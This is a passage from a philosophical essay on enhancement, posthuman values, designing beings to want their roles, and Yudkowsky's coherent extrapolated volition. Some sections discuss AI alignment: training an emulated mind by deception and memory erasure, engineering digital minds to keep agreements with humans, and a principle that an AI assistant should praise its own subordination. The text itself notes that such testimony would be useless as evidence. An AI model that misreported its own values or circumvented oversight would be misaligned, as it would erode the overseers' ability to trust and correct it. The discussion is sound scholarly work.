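Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that human beings share enough values to settle the matter. Most people care about their families, their security and, to some extent, strangers, but beyond that they disagree widely. Their shared values may include a dislike of human limits and needn't include a wish to remain human. Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values he and his readers share. That would be enough for the visitor, who needs only his own values to object to losing his friends.

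Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement may also move. Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023) presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement. Suppose that raising a capacity 5 per cent above the current best counts as moderate. Fifteen such steps, each starting from the new best, would more than double the capacity (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Fixing the limit permanently at today's level looks arbitrary. Stopping when the next step would change people's values too much would fit Agar's argument better, but each generation would still judge that step by values that earlier steps had already changed.

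Bostrom has also suggested that some posthuman values may already be ours, although we can't yet appreciate them. Agar considers a music lover who doesn't yet enjoy Bach's Mass in B Minor but would if he came to know it well. The Mass may already be among his musical values. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* reports Agar's objection to extending this idea to posthumans. A being with a much keener nose might love the smell of dog excrement, but that doesn't give us any reason to value it now. We would need a different nose to enjoy the smell, while the music lover would only have to develop a taste he already has. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore plausible for posthuman pleasures that would develop our present tastes, but not for those that would replace them.

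### Promised bliss and the unknown

Hauskeller compares transhumanist descriptions of the future with Cockaigne, a medieval land of plenty where the walls are made of sausages. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman says his people have so much pleasure that they sprinkle it in their tea, and signs the letter "your possible future self". Hauskeller thinks such writing combines a promise with an order, because it offers a huge reward to those who support enhancement. He objects that it conceals how little anyone knows about posthuman life and makes the present look worse. For example, when Bostrom imagines music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, we start to think less of Mozart.

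An old wish can still be a good one. Medieval peasants dreamed of having plenty to eat, and many of their descendants do. Hauskeller allows that utopian dreams have often helped to bring about progress, so their ancestry doesn't count for much against Bostrom. The lack of evidence is more serious. Paul's vampires had at least been human before they recommended the bite. Bostrom made up the author of the letter, along with the 170th birthday after which each day is a joy. A story like this can make a joyful posthuman life conceivable, but it can't show that such a life is likely. (The being thesis requires only that it be possible, so Hauskeller's objection is stronger against Bostrom's letter than against his paper.)

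Vaccari argues that something unknown can't give us a reason to become posthuman. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can decide to try it because it is safe, looks fun and involves flying, which she likes. But posthumanity would result from countless choices by people with different values, so nobody knows what we would be agreeing to. Vaccari also argues that greater ability doesn't reliably make a life better. He imagines that his parents have made him a mathematical genius, but he would rather drink beer and watch soap operas. He also borrows the example of Cynthia, whose great empathy could have made her a kind social worker but instead helps her to swindle pensioners.

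Bostrom answers that capacities, like money and health, are valuable because they usually make a life better, though not always. Vaccari objects that it is hard to say what counts as usual. We have a good idea of what money usually does for people, but nobody has seen a posthuman society, so Bostrom has to stipulate one.

Much of Vaccari's argument concerns the future of humanity as a whole, and it has less force against one person's choice. A woman who wants to keep her memory at the age of 120 knows well what she is asking for. Partial ignorance doesn't usually rule out having reasons to choose something, since people emigrate and have children without knowing how things will turn out. But the more a new life consists of thoughts and feelings that we can't have, the less basis a person has for choosing it. Bostrom's case is therefore most convincing for changes that Agar would call moderate,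 and for longer healthy lives.

### Choosing by present values

Blackford thinks we plausibly have no alternative to choosing by our present desires and values. We can't simply adopt the values we expect to have later, and he doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about. He applies this to Ted Chu, who argued in a 2014 book that humanity should create "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward. For Chu, human happiness is worth pursuing only as a means to this purpose. Chu doesn't claim that the outcome would be good for us, so the fit problem doesn't refute him. Blackford instead objects that Chu gives no convincing reason for anyone to adopt a goal that serves nothing they value.

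People who choose by their present values can still choose to change them. Most children want to be adults, even if they sense that adults have different priorities. Blackford uses Agnes Callard's term "aspiration" for cases like this, where someone wants to acquire the outlook that goes with a role, such as being a doctor. He contrasts it with the adventure of a young American who sets off round Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would at present be a risky adventure, because nobody has tried it and there are no mentors or manuals. Blackford therefore recommends moving through moderate enhancements first, with chances to reassess along the way.

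His advice deals well with ignorance, because if some people went first, the rest could ask them what it was like. But the pioneers' approval would have the same weakness as the vampires'. Someone open to change in general may also object to particular changes. For example, a man can be glad that his taste in music will develop and still hope that his love for his children won't fade.

### People who can redesign their own minds

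Bostrom returned to these questions in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world with fully developed technology, in which machines do all the useful work and people can reshape their bodies and minds, and asks what those people would have to live for. They could easily stop feeling bored by altering their brains so that everything fascinated them. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life, and the alteration would cure only the feeling. He also suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, for example by playing difficult games under rules that forbid shortcuts.

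This ability makes the adaptation claim almost trivially true. People who can redesign their minds can adapt themselves to life in the reformer's settlement, a pub full of football fans or a vampire's coffin. Since they could be content anywhere, they can't use contentment to decide which life to choose. A hedonist would tell them to pick whichever combination of mind and surroundings produces the most pleasure. Anyone who rejects hedonism needs another standard, such as a list of objective goods or the values people hold before they start altering themselves.

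If people go by the values they already hold, some will choose to keep feelings they could easily remove. Suppose a woman's closest friend dies, and she can adjust her mind so that she never misses him. She knows she would feel better and never regret it. She may still refuse, because she cares about her friend and thinks he is worth missing.

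## Beings created to want the life they are given

Altering the visitor is so hard to justify because he has friends and tastes to lose. The reformer could leave him alone and fill her settlement with new beings, designed from the start to suit it. They would have no earlier life to miss. Huxley's World State does something similar, but it stunts embryos that could have developed ordinary brains. The reformer needn't stunt anyone. If her new residents enjoy their lives, it is hard to see what they could complain about.

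### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of his examples, much like Harman's, is a girl who has a child at fourteen instead of waiting. Her son can't complain that she should have waited for his sake, because she would then have had a different child. The same reasoning applies to a being that someone designs for a role:

1. If its designers hadn't made it for this role, it would never have existed. They would have made nothing, or made a different being.
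2. Its life is worth living.
3. So its designers haven't made it worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. They haven't made anyone else worse off either.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
6. So the designers have done nothing wrong.

Some conclusions of this form are hard to believe. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen considers the miller's daughter who promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise, she would never have married the king, and any first child she had would have been a different person. So if the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, the promise seems to wrong nobody.

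The first step is safest when the designers start from nothing. If an embryo is already the individual who will later be the adult, removing its need for sleep changes a resident rather than replacing him. Petersen discusses a robot body that engineers could program as either a sculptor or a launderer. If the body were the person, programming it to do laundry might harm him. But dismantling the body before it was programmed would then harm him too. Petersen finds this absurd, and concludes that the person does not exist until the body is given desires.

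In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) rejects the fifth step, which he calls the person-affecting principle. It can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's order while she is away from the restaurant table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, even if she ends up no worse off. This example refutes the principle, but it depends on the husband ignoring a wish his wife already has, and a being that nobody has made yet has no wishes.

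Bales therefore adds a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. He thinks this is impermissible even if the child is better off as a slave than not existing. To explain why, he borrows Doran Smolkin's idea that we wrong someone by creating them if their life will lack some of the central goods that flourishing requires, such as autonomy. Whether the reformer's residents could complain on this ground depends on which goods are central for them. They have a complaint if special attachments are central for any complex being, but may not if such attachments are central only for human beings.

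Even if every step of the argument were sound, it wouldn't show that the reformer's settlement is a good place to live. Suppose she carelessly designs residents who score 1, when she could have designed others who would score 9. The residents who score 1 are no worse off for her carelessness, so the argument excuses it too. It would excuse her for making almost any settlement whose inhabitants had lives barely worth living.

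### Whether existence can benefit anyone

If creating the residents doesn't harm them, perhaps it benefits them, and the reformer could then claim that her ideal is good for somebody. Some philosophers think we can compare existing with never existing on an individual's behalf. If they are right, a resident at 9 is better off than if she had never existed, presumably by the full 9 points, since a life at 0 is neither better nor worse than no life.

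Others accept what Bales calls existence non-comparativism, on which no such comparison is possible. A common argument is that if existing is better for the resident, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been nobody for whom it was worse. On this view, someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, just as she has no height.

On an intermediate position, the resident's life can be good for her, since she exists, even if it isn't better for her than never existing. This seems the most sensible of the three views, partly because it can explain why nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create someone who will know only agony. Her life would be very bad for her, and we can say so without comparing it to never existing.

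The reformer therefore has beneficiaries of a sort, but none of them is already alive. Suppose a hundred people each have a welfare of 6. She adds a hundred new residents at 9, and giving them land lowers the original residents to 5. Total welfare rises from 600 to 1,400. The original residents lose 100 points between them, and the newcomers gain 900 only if existence benefits people in the comparative sense. Whether or not it does, she can't recommend the plan to the visitor as good for him. If she abandons it, nobody is deprived of a life at 9, because the beings who would have had one never exist.

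### An animal that wants to be eaten

Designing a being to fit its role seems most disturbing when the role would be dreadful for anyone else. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large cow-like animal, bred to want to be eaten and to be clever enough to explain this to customers, introduces itself to Arthur Dent as the dish of the day. Arthur says eating it would be heartless. His friend Zaphod replies that it is "better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten".

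Zaphod is probably right about that comparison. If Arthur eats steak anyway, he can hardly object that this cow consents. But Arthur may be reacting to the breeding rather than the meal. Once the animal exists, sending it back to the pasture disappoints it, which gives him some reason to eat it but doesn't show that anyone should have bred an animal with this wish. Bales makes the same distinction, since his argument is about whether to create willing servants, not how to treat those who already exist.

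The breeders could presumably have produced a cow that wanted to spend many years eating grass. But that would have been a different cow, so by Parfit's reasoning their choice did not make the cow at the table worse off.

### Petersen's machine

Petersen thinks the breeding of Adams's cow was probably impermissible, but he defends a milder version of it. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that builds people to order, out of flesh or metal, with whatever basic desires the customer selects. He considers its buttons in turn and asks what could be wrong with pressing each one. The first makes an ordinary human baby. Others make people who dislike tobacco or get unusual pleasure from sculpture or mathematics, much like the reformer's residents. Later buttons make people who love making others happy. The last ones make people who take great joy in clean laundry, well-run sewers or looking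 after one particular family's children.

Petersen's main argument compares an evolved person with a manufactured duplicate. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce human beings with an inborn passion for art or for helping others. It wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one of them, and nobody would think them less free than we are. The machine can make a molecule-for-molecule copy of such a person, and Petersen finds it very odd to say that the copy has less autonomy than the original. He then argues that if a passion for sculpture is compatible with freedom, an equally strong passion for laundry must be too.

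Kantians might object that we would be using the launderers merely as means. Petersen replies that they pursue their own ends when they wash our clothes. If one of them reasoned herself out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her carry on. If the washing ran out, we would owe it to the launderers to dirty some clothes for them to wash.

Others might object that a life of laundry is unfulfilling. Petersen applies Mill's test and replies that a launderer who knew both laundry and Shakespeare might well prefer the laundry. He notes that if the majority of experienced judges decides, which pleasures count as higher will depend on how many launderers the machine has made. He accepts that if the life really is a poor one, it might be wrong to make a launderer *instead of* a sculptor, because that would produce less well-being, even though it would harm nobody in particular. But making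 both only adds a worthwhile life to the world. If it were wrong to add a worthwhile but imperfect life, only people who could expect to have the very best children should have any.

The strongest reply is that comparing the duplicates leaves out what the designers did. Two people may have identical scars, one from a fall and the other from an assault, and only the second has someone to blame. Similarly, the evolved person and the copy may be equally happy and free, but the designers treated only the copy as equipment. Petersen isn't sure that pressing the buttons is permissible. He sometimes feels something is "ethically fishy" about it, but gives the feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to unfamiliar beings have a poor record.

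### Self-respect and the chance to change one's mind

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) think the cow's makers are to blame for its failure of self-respect. They regard the cow as the diners' equal because it can talk, plan and take an interest in other people's dinners, yet it treats its own life as less important than one tasty meal. They propose that any being with a human level of moral status should have "an appropriate appreciation of its own value". Such a being could still sacrifice itself for something great enough, as a soldier may for his friends, but a diner's enjoyment would not be a good enough reason.

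This also bears on Petersen's servants. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. His desires depend on his owner's, but his owner's don't depend on his. If his owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must have the same preferences. A launderer who simply loves clean sheets doesn't depend on an owner's desires in this way, so the objection is weaker in her case.

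It also doesn't help the makers' case that they gave Jeeves and the cow their lives. Schwitzgebel and Garza had already argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that people who create such beings probably have extra obligations to them.

A defender of the cow can reply that a self-respecting animal would have been a different individual, so this cow hasn't lost any self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza can accept that, because they appeal to what the cow owes itself and not to its welfare. But then their argument gives only a reason not to breed the cow, and doesn't show that its life is bad for it. The defender might add that such self-respect is a human ideal, and that judging the cow by it raises the fit problem again, because it treats our own condition as the ideal.

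Schwitzgebel and Garza's most difficult case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that dives into the Sun on its first and only mission. It collects valuable data for three days and dies in ecstasy. It isn't servile, and its goal is far from trivial. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up in a robot school, meets others with different values and eventually chooses the same mission. By the end, the two may differ only in their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more truly its own. They also think the ability to reflect on one's values would be "a teasing half-gift" without the opportunity to use it. They therefore want designers to give any being with that ability enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

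This is a good reason to let the reformer's residents try things other than mathematics, but it may not limit her much. Suppose she gives every resident a childhood fascination with numbers and sends them all to an open-minded school, and 990 out of 1,000 still choose proofs. Each has had a real chance to choose otherwise, and she gets the settlement she wanted. She would have to accept the ten who chose something else, and Schwitzgebel and Garza recognise that beings who may reject our values will be less useful and more dangerous than beings whose values we can fix.

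### Bales on having only someone else's desires

Bales gives the defenders of servitude nearly everything they could ask for. His imagined servants are about as sophisticated as human beings, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve from the moment they existed, and they want nothing else. He still thinks that making them would impair their autonomy, for these reasons:

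1. Autonomy depends partly on how a person stands in relation to others and on how their desires arose.
2. The servants' desires all derive from someone else's. One wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room.
3. Their creators gave them these desires for the creators' own purposes, which shows a lack of respect for the servants as agents.
4. So creating them impairs their autonomy.
5. There are strong moral reasons, though not conclusive ones, against impairing anyone's autonomy.

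He supports the second premise with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who wears what her husband likes and invites the guests he wants. Her servility seems to leave her less than self-governing, and even she has some wishes of her own.

Bales relies on a story by Alfred Mele to show that history matters to autonomy. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth isn't, so the dean hypnotises her until she is Ann's psychological twin in the ways that matter. Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, although they now have much the same mind. This contradicts Petersen's claim that exact duplicates must be equally free.

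Petersen could best respond that the dean overrode values Beth already had. He suspects that people who object to designed servants confuse creation with brainwashing. Kavka's slave child is a case of creation, but the child would presumably have ordinary human desires that slavery would frustrate, and the servants have no such desires. Bales can point to Mele's view that even desires present from creation compromise autonomy if the person can't shed them. Human beings may have some desires like this, such as the desire for warmth, but unlike the servants, they also have many others. Even so, the examples are much clearer about people who once wanted something else than about beings who never did. Bales admits that autonomy might matter only because of something in human psychology or culture, though he doubts it.

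The reformer would do better than the owners of servants on most of this. Her residents love mathematics for its own sake, not because she wants theorems. Bales suspects that a being can remain autonomous if its designer chooses its goals with its flourishing in mind and leaves it considerable freedom in pursuing them. But she must create the residents at least partly for their own good. If she wants them only to add theorems or welfare to the world, they come close to what Bales calls "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

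### Willing beings that take a long time to make

A thought experiment in which a machine produces contented people at the press of a button leaves out how anyone would make them contented. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers can't install her values directly, so they train her by trial and error over millions of subjective years. During the training they deceive her, erase her memories, make her afraid when she has unwanted thoughts and delete many versions of her. In the end she deeply and sincerely holds the values they want.

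Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's willingness at the end can't justify the process that produced it, since she could hardly have consented beforehand. The company might answer that her life is good on balance and that she wouldn't have existed without the testing. Bradley and Saad reply with Schwitzgebel's example of punching a colleague, which isn't excused by having once got her a large pay rise. The final Emma's pleasure also doesn't benefit the versions the company deleted.

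So Emma is more like the visitor, whom someone would have to change, than like a person from Petersen's machine. At first she hardly has beliefs or desires, and one could say that training forms her as an upbringing forms a child. This comparison is much less convincing once she can think coherently and says she would prefer to leave the laboratory. Bradley and Saad's example shows that the non-identity argument requires creating a being with its desires already in place, which training may not allow. They don't claim that nobody could make such a being ethically.

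Training could also produce the being's opinion of its own role. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes principles for a subordinate AI assistant, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave in the *Politics*. One principle is that the assistant should regard dependence on human governance as good for its "own well-being and excellence". An assistant that followed this principle would report that its position suited it whether or not that was true, so its testimony would be as little use as evidence as that of Huxley's Betas, who have heard all their lives how lucky they are.

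### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick's older term was "utility monster". Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than brains and need no houses or medicine. In one example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Engineers might also give them pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Evolution may not have given humans such pleasures because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much.

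How much such beings gain depends on the theory of welfare. On a simple desire theory, a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist is already completely satisfied. Creating a billion such minds would then produce a huge amount of welfare using few resources, but few people would give up anything to do so. Shulman and Bostrom note that some desire theorists discount unreasonable preferences, but they argue that digital minds could also excel at pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement.

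*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts rapid copying among the ways to create super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being who can outweigh a human with many beings who do so together. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that many modest claims add up to one enormous claim.

Whether existing people should give way also depends on whether the digital minds already exist. If they do, they can suffer and want things, and have claims like anyone else's. A simple utilitarian would then hand over everything, even if humanity died out. Under other theories, people could keep much of what they own, but Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary principles already create a problem. For instance, if every mind had an equal right to a basic income, fast-copying minds could soon reduce each share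 below what a human needs to live.

Such beings lack nothing before they are created. What they could gain gives existing people a reason to make room for them only if existing people think they should add happy lives to the world. Jan Narveson denied that we should, holding that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On his view, the claims that super-beneficiaries would have once they existed are, if anything, a reason not to create them. Nicholas Agar has argued similarly against creating posthumans. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of Narveson's view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for future generations. A more moderate view would give some weight to new happy lives and extra weight to people who already exist.

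"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who wanted to give the new minds everything would lose almost nothing by accepting it. If digital minds made the world's wealth a million times greater, people would still have a hundred times as much as they have now. But that gain depends on enormous growth. If wealth grew only tenfold, people would have a thousandth of what they have today.

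People would also need the new minds to keep the agreement once those minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most of the new minds want to uphold it, and ask whether engineering their consent is objectionable. Bales's argument doesn't rule this out. He holds that designers impair a being's autonomy if they make it nothing but a servant, but not necessarily if they ensure that it serves humans to some extent. A mind with many interests of its own and a firm commitment to leaving people their share would be closer to a citizen who respects other people's property than to Adams's cow.

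## Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

People could build a powerful AI that gives existing people what they want, instead of designing beings to want a particular life. They would still have to tell it which wants to satisfy, because people often ask for things by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that such an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, and then act on that. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His proposal, CEV for short, resembles Railton's fully informed adviser, except that the advice is for all of humanity and an AI carries it out.

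### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he decides to ask for that box. But his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky describes in four ways what is wrong with handing Fred box A. Fred would be happier on opening box B. He would look back on choosing A with regret and on choosing B with satisfaction. He wanted the diamond all along, and it is in box B. He would also have chosen B if he had known the facts. The first two descriptions concern the Fred who later opens the box, the third concerns the present Fred, and the fourth concerns an informed adviser who never opens a box. All three favour box B, so a helper doesn't have to decide whose verdict matters. In the visitor's case, the verdicts conflict. Once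 altered, he would be happy in the settlement and wouldn't regret the change, but nothing he wants now leads him there.

Yudkowsky then makes the case harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asking how he would want people to program one. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and perhaps more intelligence. By then he would have given up many of his people's beliefs, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would even recognise this later Fred. Yudkowsky also thinks different possible Freds would probably write different programs. Still, some of Fred's present wishes clearly apply. He wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

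*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly compares a hunter-gatherer with a computer scientist. The hunter wants to succeed in the hunt and become chief, while the computer scientist wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life (a simple simulation on a grid) could end up empty. Turning the hunter into the computer scientist would mean giving him new things to care about as well as correcting his mistakes, and it is unclear why those new concerns should count as what the hunter wanted.

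### What the extrapolation changes

Knowing more corrects a person's beliefs, as with the diamond, while thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, corrects their plans. Someone who has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might find a much simpler method after another week's thought. In both examples the person still wants the same thing.

Another condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were", which can change what we want. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that can read his mind finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, but that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

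The extrapolation also includes other people, because nobody develops normally in isolation. This is why Yudkowsky includes the condition that we had "grown up farther together". The extrapolation leaves out any desire that a person wouldn't want included.

In the Steve example, the change follows Fred's own wish to be less hateful, so it is much easier to defend than the reformer's alterations. It also seems to meet Williams's condition that a future life should connect with a person's present aims. But people's wishes about their characters often have little to do with their own welfare. If Fred wishes he were the sort of man who gave most of his food to strangers, the extrapolated Fred may want the actual Fred to go hungry. CEV is based on what people would want, all things considered, which combines what is good for them with what they think is right. An outcome that satisfied humanity's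 extrapolated volition could therefore be morally better than the present but worse for many of the people who wished for it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted, including "spread" and "muddle". Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would complain if he didn't get the banana but wouldn't want it if he did.

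"Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who claim to act for a friend should stay at a short distance. In his view, they should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which might go beyond a short distance.

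An AI following CEV acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. (LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that "coherent" doesn't mean an extrapolated volition has to be coherent.) Nor should the AI force people's wishes to agree, because they may turn out not to agree on anything. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect some agreement. For example, many disputes depend on factual mistakes, and the wishes of people who hate each other cancel out, while those of people who love everyone add up.

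He also wants it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be no reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This rule protects present people from alien ideals better than anything else in the proposal. If humanity's distant selves all turned out to love mathematics, they might stop the visitor from burning down a library, but they couldn't send him to the settlement.

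Yudkowsky weakened this protection in a revision two days later. He said the rules about agreement and influence needn't be part of the AI's starting program, but might be features of a later arrangement. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace a poor starting program with a better one.

### Who has a say, and who lives there

In the same revision, Yudkowsky separates two things he admits he had conflated. CEV as an "initial dynamic" is only a starting point, used to work out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing. A "Nice Place to Live" is a world people could inhabit. Yudkowsky thinks CEV might work reasonably well as such a world if it set a few background rules that anyone could learn, and didn't manage the details of people's lives. (One of today's background rules is that people grow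 old and die, which he would like to remove.) He leaves these ideas out of the starting program because they are guesses, and because some would be hard to undo.

The AI extrapolates from the minds of present people to work out what the extrapolated people would wish for. Yudkowsky wants it to do this without simulating anyone in so much detail that the simulation becomes a person, although he worries that this restriction might bias the results. If the AI manages this, fulfilling the extrapolated people's wishes can't benefit them, because they don't exist.

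The inhabitants of a Nice Place to Live would at first be people alive today, and Yudkowsky clearly means to help them. He lists their wishes for life and freedom among what the AI would take into account. Later inhabitants might number trillions or more, but the extrapolation starts from the billions who exist now. Future people's interests therefore count only as far as the extrapolated versions of present people would care about them.

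CEV could work as designed and still be terrible for some of the inhabitants. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of humanity turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. They might also exclude the other 20 per cent from all further decisions. He considers this a real possibility, but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting program because he thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world. He guesses that the program's successor would contain one.

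An alternative is to extrapolate each person separately and give everyone what their own extrapolated self wants. Yudkowsky objects that a joint decision could later hand power to individuals, but individuals who started out with separate powers couldn't later redesign the whole arrangement. He also objects that a six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult, so extrapolating its mind alone might produce an immensely capable infant. He finds this appalling and would let the majority's wishes keep children on course to become human. That seems right, but the standard for what is good for the infant then comes from adults, who already have the kind of life they recommend. Yudkowsky admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with the super-infants.

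CEV is easiest to defend in its most modest form, in which an AI gives civilisation "emergency first aid" and otherwise leaves people to decide their own future. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want this. Such aid, curing a plague for example, benefits people as they are, without requiring them to adapt. He also denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions if they conflicted with its results.

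### The Last Judge

As a safeguard, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky isn't sure this is necessary, and he thinks it would be hard to do well. Much of the America of 2000 would horrify someone from the America of 1800. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Yudkowsky concludes that any future, however good, is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us.

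If so, a judge learns very little from feeling horror. Suppose good and bad outcomes are equally likely, and a judge would feel horror at 99 per cent of the good ones and 99.9 per cent of the bad ones. A horrified judge should then think the chance of a bad outcome is about 50.2 per cent. Knowing that the inhabitants are content wouldn't help much either, since people usually approve of the customs they grew up with.

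The judge would have to look at the reasons for the horror. The visitor from 1800 objects to interracial marriage partly because of false beliefs about other races, and would presumably object less without them. In Yudkowsky's own example, which is harder, the judge sees parents weeping for infants lost to a policy like the one on super-infants, along with wise-sounding philosophical justifications for it. The judge may fully understand these justifications and still think the parents are right.

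### Finding out what is good

CEV looks like a theory on which a person's good is whatever an idealised version of them would want, so the objections to Railton's adviser might apply to it too. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) reply that CEV is a way for an AI to find out what is good, whereas ideal adviser theories define what it is for something to be good for a person. Unlike a definition, which has to be right in every case, a method of finding out need only be accurate enough, just as bathroom scales can be useful even if they are half a kilo out.

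A comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article explains why programmers want such a method. A programmer can't just tell a computer to make good chess moves, but a precise definition of winning determines what a perfect move would be, and the computer can search for approximations to it. In CEV, the AI would model how a person makes decisions, replace the beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. With Fred's beliefs corrected, the model would output box B. The comment acknowledges that this wouldn't be simple, because real people's decisions are messy.

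Bostrom calls the general strategy "indirect normativity", because programmers specify a way of working out values instead of listing them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal of this kind precisely. He claims that, as far as he knows, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution.

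Muehlhauser and Williamson apply their distinction to extrapolating a single person, which may be a necessary step towards extrapolating humanity. They adapt an idea of Bostrom's and imagine a parliament of extrapolated selves. An AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times in his life and developing in different ways, and some of them become members who vote and make trades. This avoids three of Sobel's four objections to idealised advisers. The parliament can combine conflicting verdicts, and since no member lives more than one life, nobody has to forget thousands of lives or go mad on remembering them.

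The parliament still needs rules, and its verdict may depend on them. For example, the majority preferences of the young monk's three advisers formed a cycle. If they vote as a parliament on two options at a time and keep the winner, whichever option comes up last will win. Trading might help if some members care more than others. Otherwise, the result depends on the order of voting and doesn't show which life is best for the monk. Muehlhauser and Williamson also recognise that no member can compare his life with all the rest, that a randomly chosen parliament might contain many mad members, and that the simulated members might themselves have moral claims.

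They accept that Sobel's remaining objection, that an idealised self might think his original better off dead, probably still applies. Voting can cancel out errors that differ from member to member, but not a prejudice that nearly all members share. One could seat only modestly improved members, but this would exclude the best-informed ones. Yudkowsky's distance rule would also help, because it gives distant selves little power to bring about drastic positive acts such as killing someone. But this is one of the rules he later removed from the guaranteed starting program.

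Treating CEV as a method answers Enoch's question about why anyone should idealise, because it assumes an independent fact about what is good for a person. But something other than the extrapolation must make that fact true, and Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what. They count the process as successful if it ends in a Nice Place to Live, but don't say whether the place has to be nice for people as they are now or only for people who have changed to suit it.

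### An adviser the size of a galaxy

Others accept idealising subjectivism, the bolder view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. On this view, the process does not discover an independent truth about what is valuable.

A thought experiment from the debate over this view shows how alien an idealised person could be. No human brain could hold all the relevant information, so Fred's idealised self has a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends a world of intricate machines that bounce patterns of light between tiny mirrors. It can't explain to Fred what is good about this, beyond saying that the machines produce something a bit like happiness, though probably not anything conscious. Fred would prefer a world of happy puppies, but his idealised self warns him that this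 would be a ridiculous mistake.

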